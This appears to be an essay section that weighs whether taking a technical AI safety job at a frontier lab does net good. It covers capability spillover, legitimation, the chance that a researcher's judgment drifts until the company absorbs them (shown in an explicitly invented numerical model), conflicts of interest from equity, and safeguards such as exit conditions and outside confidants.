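In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and controlling models also help companies build and sell them. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it made chatbots much more useful.

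80,000 Hours accepts that this technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of research on making models behave still reduces risk overall, though it notes that people disagree sharply about which research does. It also says that slowing down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous if computer chips pile up in the meantime. Ellen objected that chips do not accumulate on their own, because manufacturers make more of them largely to fill AI companies' orders. That is a good objection to the general argument about delay, but it doesn't show how much any particular piece of safety research speeds up AI development. Better security for a model's files, for instance, probably adds very little to what the model can do.

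Managers can also move people away from safety work. Ellen warned that a company may tell a safety researcher to work on something else, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs. It advises people to notice such changes and act on them, which employees can do only if they are in a position to refuse.

Ellen's other main objection is that a company gains credibility by looking serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. After Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) similarly suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become more important in the competition for talent. Critics of safer nuclear weapons made a comparable argument about large arsenals. The record gives their argument little support, but the comparison is limited because warheads,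 unlike AI companies, did not need to attract customers or recruits.

Carlsmith responded by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic so that nobody would mistake his joining for a general endorsement. This helps people who read his very long post, but many others will know only that someone prominent for worrying about AI now works there. One of Ellen's commenters replied that companies would advertise their safety work anyway, just a little less convincingly. The difference is probably that small when an unknown researcher stays away, but larger when a famous one does.

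### Four disputed quantities

Most of these disagreements concern one of four quantities:

- **S**, the safety a researcher adds in a year, beyond what the next person hired would have added;
- **C**, the harm from the capability progress that the researcher adds;
- **L**, the harm from legitimation, the credibility that the company gains;
- **d**, the chance each year that the researcher's judgment drifts until the company has absorbed them.

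In the first year, the net effect is S − C − L. Suppose that absorption happens at the end of a year, and that an absorbed researcher adds no further safety but still adds to C and L. The expected net effect in year t is then:

S × (1 − d)^(t − 1) − C − L

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. S is 10 units a year, C is 4, L is 2 and d is 15 percent.

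| Year | Chance of being unabsorbed at the start | Expected safety gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 85% | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 72% | 7.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 61% | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.2 | −0.8 |

The chance that the insider has not been absorbed after four years is about 52 percent (0.85^4). On average, the job does good at first, barely breaks even in the fourth year and does harm from the fifth. Its net benefit over the first four years is 7.9 units. If the yearly chance of absorption were 30 percent instead of 15, that benefit would fall to 1.3 units but remain positive.

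The assumption about the next person hired can turn the net effect negative in the first year, even with no drift. If that person would have added 5 of the 10 units of safety, S falls to 5 and the net effect is −1. But if they would also have added half as much capability progress and half as much credibility, C and L fall by half too, and the net effect is +2.

People on both sides tend to apply the replaceability argument only where it helps their case. One commenter on Ellen's post defended taking even capability jobs because somebody else would do the work just as well, but did not discount the newcomer's concern for safety in the same way. Elmore, asked what would happen if all the safety-minded employees left at once, said that "almost nothing would change at the labs". If so, S is close to zero, but C should be small as well, which leaves legitimation and silence as the main harms.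 Elmore's emphasis on silence is consistent with this.

The evidence is mixed on whether someone who turns down a safety job would be replaced by someone about as good. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that far more people want to join safety teams than the teams can hire, which suggests a strong runner-up. 80,000 Hours infers from the high salaries and fast hiring that talent is scarce. Both could be right if there are many applicants but few good ones. A candidate could ask the hiring manager how close the decision was, but the manager is trying to recruit them, so the answer may be biased.

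The example is crude in other ways. An absorbed researcher may still do useful work, or may do extra harm by defending the company in public. People can also recover their judgment. The figure for the fifth year averages researchers who are still unabsorbed, who each add 4 units, with absorbed ones, who each subtract 6. The unabsorbed researchers should stay and the absorbed ones should leave, but the absorbed ones are less likely to see a reason to. If everyone left as soon as the company had absorbed them, the four-year total would rise from 7.9 units to 12.7, so even a fairly good way of detecting absorption would be worth having.

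### What equity does

AI companies pay their staff partly in stock, which vests over time. Employees who leave before a vesting date lose the shares due that day. Coxon told Mills that nobody at Anthropic receives any shares until they have worked there for six months.

Employees who leave an AI company forfeit their unvested stock, which makes leaving expensive. They keep their vested stock, which gives them a financial interest in the company's success for as long as they hold it. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may therefore hesitate to hire former employees who still own shares.

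The conflict is sharpest for those who decide whether a model is safe to release. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl pointed out that these people could lose huge sums by warning of a danger, since their shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models. He proposed paying them in cash. A commenter who had earlier raised a similar proposal replied that the strongest objection was that a warning is more convincing from someone who loses money by giving it. Scholl answered that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how much the estimate cost the person who made it. That is right in principle, but colleagues do take that cost into account.

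Cost is a weaker objection to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of stock. One commenter estimated that a company with a thousand engineers and researchers would need about $600 million more in cash each year to stop paying them in stock. Doing this for only 50 risk evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The company would have to say clearly who the evaluators were, and people might hesitate to move in and out of the role.

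Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually make it easier for employees to sell their shares and invest elsewhere. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. In the meantime, their savings depend on one volatile stock, whatever they think of the company.

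Many employees plan to give much of the money away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program, in which the company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each a newer employee pledges. Employees who pledge shares give up the chance to get rich from them, but pledging can increase an altruist's conflict of interest. With a three-for-one match, a charity receives four shares for each one pledged, so a $10 fall in the share price costs the charity $40. An employee who cares a great deal about that charity has a strong reason to avoid doing anything that would lower the price.

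Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. Canelakes found that the company's prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they do even less to remove a conflict of interest.

Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now. He thought the conflict of interest was real, but he also gave weight to donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects later. He intends to live in a way that would let him resign, or see the shares fall, without hardship, though he still has a financial stake in the share price.

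### Which protections have evidence behind them

Nobody has tested any of the usual protections on AI safety researchers, and the evidence from elsewhere is uneven.

Declining equity has the best indirect support. Money clearly affects results in other fields, as with drug trials that favor their sponsors, so removing a financial stake removes at least one source of bias. Others remain, because a safety researcher paid entirely in cash still wants a good reference and a promotion. The prospect of a job was enough to make patent examiners favor firms that later hired them, even though they owned no shares in those firms.

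Two people's departures offer some support for written exit conditions. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining it disappeared, and Leike left OpenAI after it failed to provide the computing power it had promised. But both men might have left with or without written conditions, and Anthropic wrote down conditions for pausing and later withdrew them. People can abandon a condition they have written down, but anyone with a copy can see that their position has changed.

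A condition for leaving also has to name something that people can observe. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested publishing "yellow lines", which would make a person seriously reconsider the job, and "red lines", which would oblige them to leave. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he said he would consider being unable to write as much as he wanted a strong reason to leave. The agreement is easy to check, but the condition depends on how he feels about his output, and a busy, contented employee could easily change his mind about that. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, but he didn't say what would show that the time had come, and a reader asked him for the conditions.

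80,000 Hours most strongly recommends having outside confidants. It advises people to stay in close contact with others who want to reduce the risks and to have friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. The evidence again comes from single cases such as Zarkesh's, and he may have partly adopted the views of the outsiders he talked to. A confidant who always wants the researcher to quit is no more useful than a colleague who always wants them to stay. Confidentiality makes it difficult to confide in outsiders, and OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 over how they handled sensitive information. It therefore helps to choose conditions that a confidant can check from public events, such as whether the company delayed a release when its own policy required it.

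Fixed review dates have the least evidence supporting them. They take little effort and might catch slow changes, but NASA held formal reviews before shuttle flights, and its engineers used them to accept a little more damage each time. A review is more likely to work if the researcher compares a written account of the present situation with what they wrote before joining, rather than with the last review, and if the confidant reads both.

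All these protections guard only against drift in a researcher's judgment. A researcher whose judgment stays sound still advances the company's capabilities and lends it credibility. Someone who expects those harms to outweigh the safety gain in the first year should turn the job down, however good their safeguards are.
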